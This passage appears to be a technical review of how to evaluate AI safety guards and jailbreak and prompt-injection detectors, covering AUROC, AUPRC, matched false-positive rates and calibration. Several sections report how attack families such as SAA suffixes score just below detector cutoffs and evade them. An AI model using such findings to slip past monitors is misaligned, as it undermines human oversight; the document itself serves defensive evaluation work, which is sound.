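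Another way of writing AUROC, used by McDermott and colleagues, explains the gap. If the cutoff is set just low enough to catch each harmful input in turn, AUROC is one minus the average of the resulting FPRs. An AUROC of 0.942 therefore means that, on average, 5.8% of benign prompts score above an attack.

In the normal model, that average covers a wide range. Half of the attacks score above 98.7% of benign prompts, but a minority score much lower and need a much higher FPR, which pulls the average up. The SAA scores are close together, so nearly all of the attacks need an FPR slightly above 5%. When the measured FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or 11 more false alarms on the 500 benign test prompts, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%.

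A second family, PAIR, had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.936 with the same detector and model, and MTK caught 76.8% of it at the same cutoff.

The attack's wording seems to make the scores cluster just below the cutoff. The published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which could instead have caused the clustering, so Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different requests into the attack. The results hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.940 and detection of 11.2%. With the suffix removed, MTK detected 93.5% of the same requests.

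Tehabsim and colleagues note that the 11.4% is fragile, since a slightly different sample of benign prompts could have moved the cutoff past the whole cluster. They contrast it with the same attack on Llama-3, where MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but detected 0.2%, which they describe as a stable miss.

### Five detectors on four models

In the full study, Tehabsim and colleagues ran five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of jailbreaks. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's internal states with those of stored benign and malicious prompts, GradSafe makes a similar comparison with gradients, HiddenDetect looks for signals related to refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth detector is a baseline that reads only the text and flags passages with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns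 low probability.

The cutoffs were first set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At those cutoffs, MTK's FPR on real user prompts from ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

Chance variation in a sample of 200 would explain an FPR of up to about 9%. The rest arose because Dolly prompts tended to score lower than real ones, which made the cutoff too low. Sample size doesn't explain it, because MTK cutoffs set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower FPRs.

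The cutoff that caused the excess false alarms also made detection look better. On Llama-2, MTK detected an average of 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly cutoff, but 57.0% after the researchers reset the cutoff on ToxicChat. Its AUROC was the same both times because only the cutoff had changed.

With cutoffs set on real user prompts, the results on Llama-3 were as follows. Each figure is an average over the twelve attack families.

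| Detector | AUROC | Detection, 1% budget | Detection, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

At the 1% false-positive budget, the three detectors with the highest AUROC rank in reverse order by detection rate. Differences in false-positive rate don't explain the reversal, since the linear probe had the lowest measured false-positive rate of the three. The probe's average detection rate of 41.6% was the highest for any internal detector on any of the four models.

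The perplexity baseline has an AUROC not far above chance but nearly matches MTK at 1%. It catches every SAA attack, because the suffixes look like nonsense, but does much worse on attacks written in fluent language. A narrow detector like this may be useful alongside another guard, but a team choosing by AUROC would probably discard it.

The table isn't a good basis for choosing which detector to buy or build. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking because they had to adapt GradSafe to every model except Llama-2 and also used an adapted version of HiddenDetect.

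Threshold-free metrics help distinguish two reasons for low detection. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't score the attacks above benign prompts. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA, so the attacks usually scored lower than benign prompts. In an operating-point failure, the ranking is good overall but the attacks score below the cutoff that the budget requires, as with MTK on SAA. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but detection below 20% on at least one attack family of 50 or more prompts.

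The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. For MTK on Llama-2, a deployer who could accept an FPR of about 8% would catch the SAA attacks in the test. For HiddenDetect on Llama-3, no tolerable FPR would help. An operating-point failure can occur even when the cutoff is well placed. If the deployer can't accept an FPR above 5%, the cutoff is already as low as it can go, and only different scores would raise detection.

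Changing the stored prompts that MTK uses for comparison does change its scores. The researchers replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and reset the cutoff. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

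Across 50 runs of the released code that randomly redrew the stored prompts, MTK's average AUROC varied relatively little, but its detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in the released configuration ranked first or second of the 50 by average AUROC on every model, so a single published run may be unusually favourable.

These attackers did not adapt to the detectors, and attackers who did would probably evade them more often. The benign prompts come from two public collections, and automatic tools supplied the WildChat labels. Detection here means recognising an attack prompt, whether or not the attack would have worked. In a manual check of 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

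### AUROC depends on which benign inputs are in the test

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open models and measured AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests. The same probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, such as spreading malware and analysing it after an attack.

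The original cutoffs, set to catch about 95% of harmful requests, still caught 94% to 100% of them but also blocked 69% to 99% of legitimate requests. False alarms stayed low on XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a team that tested only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

Refitting the cutoffs helped only partly. When Schwarz fitted them on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the FPR was still 23% to 33%. Yet the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. A guard scores requests one at a time and must apply the same cutoff to every topic, so a legitimate question about one topic can outscore a harmful request about another.

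Language models wrote the candidate pairs and Schwarz selected and labelled them, so the exact error rates may not hold for real traffic. Still, the drop in AUROC is large enough that a value of 0.99 on easy benign prompts doesn't show how well a classifier would perform in a deployment with many security researchers.

AUROC can also stay almost constant while a deployed guard gets worse. When Shire and Kim updated the models their probes ran on, AUROC barely changed, but false alarms rose fifteenfold.

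### Why AUPRC changes with prevalence

Some researchers prefer AUPRC because harmful inputs are rare in practice. To calculate it, set the cutoff at each harmful input's score in turn, note the precision, and average the results. McDermott and colleagues write this as

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of all inputs flagged)

with the average taken over the harmful inputs. Prevalence affects both the factor in front and the share flagged, so the same guard with the same ROC curve has a different AUPRC on a different mix of inputs. A guard that scores at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.61 is therefore close to chance on a test set that is half harmful, but far above chance when 1% of inputs are harmful.

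The ten prompts from the earlier example show the effect, because two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order: a benign prompt at 0.62 is above a harmful one at 0.55, and a benign prompt at 0.41 is above a harmful one at 0.34. The table gives both metrics before and after correcting each pair. The last column is calculated with the same detection rates and FPRs, but with 99 benign inputs for each harmful one.

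| Scores | AUROC | AUPRC, 50% harmful | AUPRC, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Upper pair corrected | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Lower pair corrected | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Correcting either pair raises AUROC by the same amount. AUPRC rises more when the upper pair is corrected, and at 1% prevalence correcting the lower pair hardly changes it. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, and they argue that a rare class alone does not make AUPRC a better metric. They found 424 papers that claim it does, 167 of them without a citation.

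Their advice is to use AUROC where misses are serious and AUPRC where false alarms are. The advice for serious misses assumes that the deployer will choose a low cutoff, but a guard allowed only a 1% false-positive rate needs a high cutoff however serious each miss is. For such a guard, AUPRC puts more weight on the part of the ranking that matters, provided the test set has a realistic proportion of harmful examples. Most safety benchmarks, including SEA-SafeguardBench, are far from that proportion.

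AUPRC carries a further risk if some groups of inputs contain more harm than others. McDermott and colleagues ran simulations with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%. Selecting models by AUPRC improved ranking mainly within the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened ranking within the second. The effect was milder and less consistent on real datasets, where the groups differed less. A team that picks a guard for several languages by its overall AUPRC should probably check each language separately.

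### Partial AUROC and detection at a stated FPR

A simple fix is to measure the area under the ROC curve only up to a maximum FPR, such as 5%. Dividing this partial AUROC by 0.05 gives the average detection rate over that range. This average would be about 0.56 for the normal scores in the earlier calculation. For MTK on the SAA attacks, it can't be more than 0.114, because MTK detected only 11.4% of them even at an FPR of 5.4%.

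Partial AUROC is a reasonable choice when a team knows it needs a low false positive rate (FPR) but hasn't chosen the exact limit. Like AUROC, it can hide which guard is better at a given cutoff, since two ROC curves can cross even below 5% FPR. Published values are also hard to compare unless papers state the maximum FPR and the scaling. Some software rescales the result so that a random guard gets 0.5, which can make a weak guard look decent.

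If the false-positive budget is known, the detection rate at that FPR is easier to interpret than AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting this rate separately for each attack family, with AUROC as a supplement. They cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who argue that AUROC averages over high FPRs that have no practical relevance.

Researchers get this number in two ways. Akinrele and Gowda read it off the test set's own ROC curve, which shows the best the guard could do on those inputs at that FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues set the cutoff on one set of benign prompts, applied it to another, and reported the resulting FPR. The second method is closer to deployment because it includes the error in setting the cutoff.

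The main drawback of comparing detection at 1% FPR is noise. If a cutoff flags 5 of 500 benign prompts, the measured FPR is 1%, but the true FPR could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. In the normal model with an AUROC of 0.942, detection would be 31% at the low end of that range and 59% at the high end. A small difference in detection between two guards at 1% FPR therefore means little without a large benign sample.

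### The H-measure

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a more basic statistical objection to AUROC and proposed an alternative called the H-measure. Suppose that, in the cost formula from Hu's study, each false alarm costs c and each miss costs 1 − c. If c is known, the best cutoff is the one with the lowest cost. If c is unknown, one can find the lowest cost for each possible c and average the results, giving more weight to likelier values. Hand showed that ranking guards by AUROC amounts to taking this average with weights that depend on each guard's own scores. Two guards in the same comparison are then judged on different assumptions about how bad a miss is, which makes little sense because the cost of a miss depends on the deployment, not the guard.

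The H-measure uses the same weights for every guard:

H = 1 − (average lowest cost for the guard) / (average lowest cost for a guard that cannot separate the classes)

An H of 0.4 means that the guard removes 40% of the cost that would remain with a useless one.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result holds only if users always choose the best cutoff. They instead took the score of a randomly chosen input as the cutoff and made all values of c equally likely. The weights are then the same for every classifier, and with equal weight on the two classes

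expected cost = (1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected cost. Even a perfect ranker has a cost of 1/4, because a randomly chosen cutoff is often a bad one. They also showed that H is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and argued that Hand's original choice of weights was no less arbitrary than equal weights.

In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) accept the derivation but object to the random cutoff, which assumes the cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. They call this a strong assumption that people make without realising it. The objection seems right for guards, because a deployer with a 1% budget is less likely to flag 90% of traffic than 1%.

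Someone still has to choose the H-measure's weights, and the default suits guards poorly. In 2012, Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a default for data with one rare class, a beta distribution whose most likely value of c equals the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, that value means a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But the distribution is so wide that only about 19% of its weight falls on cases where a miss is at least nine times as bad. A deployer who thinks one missed attack is as bad as hundreds of false alarms would have to replace the default, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos encourage users to do anyway.

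Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later addressed the disagreement more generally, arguing that the right metric depends on how the user will choose the cutoff and what they know when they choose it. H suits a team that can give a rough range for how harmful a miss is but has no fixed budget for false alarms. For a team with a fixed budget, Hand and Anagnostopoulos's own discussion points to the simpler method of setting the cutoff to flag the chosen share of benign inputs and measuring the resulting errors.

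## Comparing guards at the same false-positive rate

Guards can differ widely in how much they flag at their default settings. *Poly-Guard* includes benign items based on the California Bar's rules for lawyers. On average across twelve risk categories, Llama Guard 2 flagged 90% of these items, Llama Guard 4 flagged 63%, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 11%, and ShieldGemma 2B none. A fair comparison requires adjusting each guard's cutoff until they all flag the same share of benign items, then checking which guard detects the most harmful items.

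### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two guards, A and B, score the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts.

| Guard and cutoff | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | 600 | 10 | 0.745 |
| B, default | 850 | 120 | 0.863 |
| A, lower cutoff | 900 | 120 | 0.891 |
| B, higher cutoff | 450 | 10 | 0.616 |

At the default cutoffs, B has a much higher F1. But if A's cutoff is lowered until it flags 12% of benign prompts, as B does, A detects 90% of harmful prompts and B detects 85%. If B's cutoff is instead raised until it flags 1% of benign prompts, as A does by default, B's detection rate falls to 45%, compared with A's 60%. A is better at both false-positive rates, so B's higher F1 is due only to its default cutoff.

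Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found a real reversal of this kind. They fine-tuned a Llama model as a guard and ran it with and without reasoning before its verdict. Reasoning improved accuracy at the default cutoff of 0.5, where the guard detected 77% of harmful items but flagged 15% of benign ones. At a 1% FPR, the guard detected 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without it, averaged over nine datasets.

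Reasoning tended to push scores towards 0% or 100%, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, a safe prompt's score rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. False alarms like this score as high as the clearest attacks, so a cutoff high enough to avoid them also misses many attacks.

### The procedure

1. Run every guard on identical items and save the raw scores. Logits are safer than rounded probabilities, because an overconfident guard may give many different items a score that rounds to 1.
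2. Split the benign items at random into two parts. Use one part to set the cutoffs, and leave the other part and the harmful items untouched. Keep paraphrases of the same item together.
3. Choose a false-positive rate. For each guard, find the lowest cutoff that flags no more than that share of the first benign part. With 1,000 benign items and a 1% rate, this is the tenth-highest score, unless the eleventh is tied with it.
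4. Apply these cutoffs to the untouched items, and count the detections and false alarms.
5. Calculate a paired bootstrap interval for each difference between guards.
6. Publish the whole ROC curve as well, since readers may have other false-positive budgets.

Anyone can already do this for most of the models in Safety-Flag, using the scores that Hu released.

The FPR on the untouched items will rarely match the target exactly, so it belongs in the results next to the detection rate. A guard with an FPR of 1.4% has an advantage in detection rate over one at 0.8%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports the measured FPR divided by its target, so a value of 1 means the cutoff is on target. It also repeats the random split, which shows how much the result depends on which benign items set the cutoff.

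The false-positive rate (FPR) should be calculated by counting flags at the actual cutoff. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 classifiers whose public code estimated error rates by interpolating between the cutoffs on the ROC curve. For one classifier, the code gave an FPR of 50.0% at a cutoff of 0.5, but only 23 of the 1,500 benign items (1.5%) were flagged. That classifier was a decision stump, which can output only two scores, so the code was averaging two distant points. Direct counting changed the FPR for 19 of the 21 classifiers.

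A paired bootstrap estimates how much a difference between two guards depends on the choice of test items. Each round draws 1,000 harmful items at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 in the test and calculates both guards' detection rates on that draw. It does the same with the benign items to calculate the FPRs. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

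Using the same draw for both guards narrows the interval for the difference between them, because guards often make errors on the same items. In the example at a 12% FPR, suppose both guards catch 820 harmful prompts, A alone catches 80, and B alone catches 30. The paired interval for A's five-point lead is about ±2.0 points, whereas treating the two results as independent would give ±2.9. These intervals leave out the error in setting the cutoffs. Including it requires resampling the benign items from the first part too, and resetting the cutoffs each time.

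A logarithmic FPR axis works well for plotting the full curve. Chegini and colleagues use one, and it gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as 10% to 100%.

### Guards that do not fit the procedure

A guard that returns only a label has one operating point, so the other guards' cutoffs have to be set to match its false-positive rate (FPR). If it flags 4% of benign items, detection should be compared with every other guard at a 4% FPR. Two label-only guards with different FPRs are harder to compare, unless one detects more harmful items and also has a lower FPR. A third guard that returns scores can serve as a reference, because it can be compared with each of the two at that guard's own FPR.

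A guard with two modes should appear as two separate points, each using the same mode on every benchmark. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* takes the better mode on each benchmark when it averages F1. For English prompts, this gives the 8B model an average of 90.0, with strict mode on five benchmarks and loose mode on two. Strict mode throughout would average 86.2. A deployer could get the higher figure only by knowing which benchmark each prompt resembled.

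Guards can also be compared at an FPR between those of the two modes. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard detected 47% of harmful texts at a 7% FPR in loose mode and 84% at a 46% FPR in strict mode. Using strict mode on a random third of inputs and loose mode on the rest would detect about 59% at a 20% FPR. Few teams would deploy a guard this way, but the result can be fairly compared with another guard's detection rate at a 20% FPR.

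**Tied scores can put the target out of reach.** If 3% of benign items share a guard's top score, no cutoff gives a 1% FPR, because the guard must flag either all of those items or nothing. This often happens when a model writes out its confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for a confidence from 0 to 100 and also read its token probabilities. Without reasoning, the stated confidence detected nothing at a 1% FPR on five of the nine datasets. On XSTest, the token probabilities gave 94.9% detection.

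Where token probabilities aren't available, a comparison should report the lowest FPR above zero that the guard can reach, and compare the other guards at that rate. Processing the scores can also limit which FPRs a guard can reach. Isotonic regression, a method of correcting probabilities, can merge different scores into ties. In the vision-language study discussed below, this left one model with a 2.5% FPR on its training data when the target was 5%.

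**Different harm policies.** Guards miss some harmful items because their policies don't cover them. In Hu's tests, ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four harms, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories. One solution is to report one comparison on the harms that every guard's policy covers, which is better for judging the classifiers, and another on everything the deployer wants to block, which is better for choosing a guard.

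A guard's policy also affects how it scores benign items. If the policy forbids something that the benchmark labels benign, matching FPRs raises that guard's cutoff and lowers its detection of every other harm, so it helps to read the highest-scoring benign items before setting any cutoffs.

Matching FPRs doesn't correct for any advantage a guard gets from being trained on data like the benchmark's. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, so Hu reports those results separately. In *PromptShield* (2025), the prompt-injection detector of the same name caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% FPR, while the closest earlier detector caught 20.4%. Cutoffs can't explain such a gap, but PromptShield's developers built both its training data and the test, so similarity between the two may explain part of it.

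New test items can reveal overfitting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard 8B fell from 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. But the new prompts also hid their intent in context, so the score may have dropped because they were harder, not because of overfitting.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger fall for ProtectAI's injection detector, from an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data to 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from JBB-Behaviors. The paper attributes this to memorisation. However, JBB-Behaviors consists of plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and there is little reason for an injection detector to flag either.

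### PIDS-Bench

Some gaps between guards remain however the cutoffs are set. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. They trained three of the detectors themselves: a word-frequency model and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. Two more, from ProtectAI and a project called DeBERTa-PI, are published injection detectors. The last two, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 1B, are meant for broader safety uses.

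The benchmark has 40,479 distinct prompts, including an ordinary test set of 3,918. It also has 1,472 "hard-benign" prompts, which discuss subjects such as security or system prompts without attempting an attack. Of these, 872 come from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and Shire and Kim wrote the other 600 for the benchmark. Two annotators independently checked whether 200 of the hard-benign prompts were benign and agreed on 199.

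Shire and Kim tuned the cutoffs of their own detectors on validation data, but ran the other four at their default cutoffs. They compare F1, detection rates and false-positive rates only among detectors with similar cutoff rules, since differences between detectors with different rules could come from the cutoffs alone.

Even within a group, the cutoffs varied widely. Shire and Kim trained each detector five times with different random seeds and chose the cutoff with the best validation F1 each time. DeBERTa's five cutoffs were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, although its F1 on the ordinary test set was about 0.988 in every run.

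This is probably because few prompts had intermediate scores. In one DeBERTa run, 63% of the hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore changes few decisions, so F1 is nearly flat between those values and small differences can determine where it peaks.

F1 had not revealed DeBERTa's high false-positive rate on hard-benign prompts. At a cutoff of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts in the ordinary test set, but 31% of the hard-benign prompts from public collections and 48% of those written for the benchmark.

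Shire and Kim then tried cutoffs from 0 to 1 for every run of their three detectors, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and an FPR of at most 10% on the hard-benign prompts from public collections. No cutoff met both targets in any run. The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Detector | Validation-tuned cutoffs | Hard-benign FPR at those cutoffs | Lowest hard-benign FPR with F1 ≥ 0.95 |
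|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.518 | 45% | 24% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112 to 0.664 | 47% | 28% |
| DeBERTa | 0.010 to 0.904 | 33% | 23% |

Badly chosen cutoffs therefore don't fully explain these false alarms. The detectors score many harmless prompts about security as high as real attacks, so raising the cutoff to remove enough of the false alarms would make the detectors miss too many attacks.

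How many is too many depends on the F1 requirement. In a separate analysis, DistilBERT could reach a 5% FPR on the whole hard-benign set, but it then caught only 79% of attacks. The paper's figures for DeBERTa conflict. It reports 15.5% as the lowest hard-benign FPR at which DeBERTa still catches half the attacks, but also reports that DeBERTa can reach 10% while catching 92%. The second result would imply an F1 of about 0.95 or more, which would meet both targets on the whole set. The exact limit is uncertain, but even 10% is far above the 1.2% on ordinary prompts.

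Shire and Kim added 419 benign training examples with security-related language and retrained the detectors. DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48% to 0.1% on the hard-benign prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on those from public collections. A comparison that used only the first kind would greatly understate how often the retrained detector flags hard-benign prompts from other sources.

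The results also show that resampling test items doesn't capture all the uncertainty. The bootstrap interval for DeBERTa's 31.4% runs from 28.8% to 34.2%, but the standard deviation between training runs was 5 percentage points. A comparison of training methods, rather than of particular trained guards, should therefore include several training runs per method.

Some comparisons between the groups are still possible. DeBERTa-PI flagged 80% of hard-benign prompts at its default cutoff and still flagged 69% at a higher cutoff of 0.986. At both cutoffs it also detected fewer attacks than Shire and Kim's DeBERTa, so the choice of cutoff doesn't explain the gap. However, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa had the advantage of training on similar attacks.

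Shire and Kim are less convincing when they suggest that training specifically on injections causes DeBERTa's extra false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 38% of hard-benign prompts, while PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 15% and 18%. But these two broader guards also caught only 37% and 42% of attacks, and DeBERTa would raise fewer false alarms too if its cutoff were high enough to miss that many. A fair test would set DeBERTa's cutoff for a 15% false-positive rate on hard-benign prompts and then compare its detection rate with PromptGuard 2's.

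ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of attacks at its default cutoff. This supports the idea that it scored zero on JBB-Behaviors at least partly because it was tested on a kind of harm it wasn't built to detect.

### The effect of prompt wording

When a general-purpose model acts as a guard, the guard consists of both the model and the wording of its instructions. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* tested the effect of changing the wording on seven models that read both images and text. Each model judged every input under 15 differently worded prompts, which all asked it to begin its answer with U for unsafe or S for safe. Some prompts allowed a short explanation after the letter, and others allowed only the letter.

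The same input's score had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and benchmark. Paraphrases with the same kind of output instruction accounted for 87% of the variation. A cutoff of 0.5 can therefore be strict under one wording and permissive under another. In Hu's tests, paraphrasing the policy changed false-positive rates by up to 48 percentage points, although the main direction of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 cases.

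Wording can also affect the ranking, and moving the cutoff won't fix that. For Gemma-3-12B, one wording had an AUROC of 0.37 on the training data, which is worse than chance, while the other 14 had between 0.72 and 0.79. Chegini and colleagues found that telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its detection rate on ToxicChat at a 1% FPR from 21.5% to 40.1% when it reasoned first. A fair comparison should put the same effort into finding a good wording for each model, using separate data, and then keep that wording fixed.

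The vision-language study also set cutoffs for a 5% FPR on one benchmark, UnsafeBench, and applied them to another, HoliSafe-Bench. It compared the average score over all 15 wordings with the score from the single wording that had the highest detection rate on the UnsafeBench training data within the 5% limit. On UnsafeBench test data, both had an FPR of about 6%, averaged over the seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, the FPR was 17.4% for the average score and 16.2% for the single wording.

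At these cutoffs, the average score detected 5.1 percentage points more of the unsafe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench. The study then matched the FPRs, using HoliSafe-Bench's own labels, to see which scores better separated safe from unsafe inputs. The average score detected 2.4 points more at a 10% FPR and 1.3 points more at 5%, but 0.9 points less at 1%.

Comparing detection rates can be misleading when the cutoffs give different false-positive rates, as the results for the model MiniCPM-V 4.5 show. With the cutoffs from UnsafeBench, the average score detected 54% of unsafe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench at a false-positive rate of 25%, while the single wording detected 8% at a false-positive rate of 1.4%. When both had a false-positive rate of 5%, the average score detected 19.8% and the single wording 20.9%.

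## Measuring and correcting calibration

Matching guards at the same false-positive rate uses only the order of each guard's scores, not their accuracy as probabilities. If the scores were accurate probabilities, 90% of the inputs scored 0.9 would be harmful, but for most guards the actual share is quite different from 90%. The error matters to a team that sends every input scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer, or that expects a cutoff of 0.9 to flag only near-certain cases.

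### Expected calibration error

A guard's scores are calibrated if, for every value s,

P(harmful | score = s) = s

Most papers measure something slightly different. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration through confidence, the probability a model gives to the label it chose. For a guard with a cutoff of 0.5, confidence is the larger of the score and one minus the score, so a prompt scored 0.1 gets a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.9. Perfect calibration then means

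P(verdict is correct | confidence = p) = p

This condition is weaker than the first. Suppose a guard scores half its inputs 0.9, all of them harmful, and the other half 0.1, of which 20% are harmful. Its verdicts are correct for 100% of the first half and 80% of the second. The average is 90%, which matches its confidence of 0.9 in each verdict. Yet the inputs scored 0.1 are harmful twice as often as a score of 0.1 implies.

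Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of verdicts in the bin and N is the total. Here is an example with 200 verdicts in three bins.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
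| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 60% | 15 | 75% | 15 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.9 to 1 | 150 | 98% | 129 | 86% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.10 × 15 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.75 × 12, or 12%. The guard is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of the gaps.

### Bins, sample size and class mix

Merging the two lower bins in this example gives one bin of 50 verdicts, 36 of them correct, with an average confidence of 72%. Its accuracy is also 72%, so its gap disappears and the ECE drops from 12% to 9%, although the guard hasn't changed.

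Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that the usual 15 bins of equal width give a less accurate estimate than bins with equal numbers of examples. The choice of bins can affect which method is selected for correcting a model's probabilities. For each of ten image classifiers, they used ECE to choose among three such methods. The usual version of ECE agreed with a more careful estimate for only three of the ten classifiers, while their own version agreed for seven. Large differences in ECE are less likely to depend on the choice of bins. Hu calculated ECE for the general-purpose models in Safety-Flag with both kinds of bin, and the models ranked in the same order.

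Small samples inflate ECE, because chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated guard gives ten verdicts at 80% confidence, their accuracy will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average. With 1,000 verdicts, the average difference is about 1 point. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 examples, and its measured ECE was well above zero.

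ECE also depends on the mix of harmful and benign inputs. In a test with only harmful prompts, a guard that flagged everything with a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of zero. Even on Hu's balanced items, the overall ECE averages very different errors. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags most benign content, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. OLMo had the lowest overall ECE of the five ranked models, even though it missed the largest number of harmful items.

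### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues presented the first broad audit of guards at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested nine guards from 2023 and 2024: three generations of Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis, WildGuard, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project. All nine classify responses, and six also classify prompts. They left out commercial services because those services' scores can't be read directly as probabilities.

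On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE, 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, 28.5%. On responses, average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues call an ECE above 10% poor, and by that standard every average was poor on both tasks.

The most common fault was overconfidence. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. The Aegis guards and MD-Judge showed this pattern less strongly and, according to an appendix, are not overconfident.

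On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points of the ECE come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were correct more often than their confidence implied. This is because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. Liu and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt WildGuard's reliability in deployment, but underconfidence is a much less worrying calibration error than confidently passing attacks.

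Llama Guard 2 was also poorly calibrated on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts. It caught 92 of them, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.5%.

Liu and colleagues also found that a guard's ECE depends on which model wrote the responses. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. Each of the ten models supplied only 33 to 69 answers, so some of this variation is probably due to chance, but a gap of 39 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

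### Guards from 2025 and 2026

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration for 13 guards, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and the team's own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, instead of predicting a single verdict word. The table shows eight of the 13 guards. AUPRC and F1 are averages over six datasets, and the last two columns also include a seventh dataset of harmless prompts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the guard's score and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign), so lower is better.

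| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
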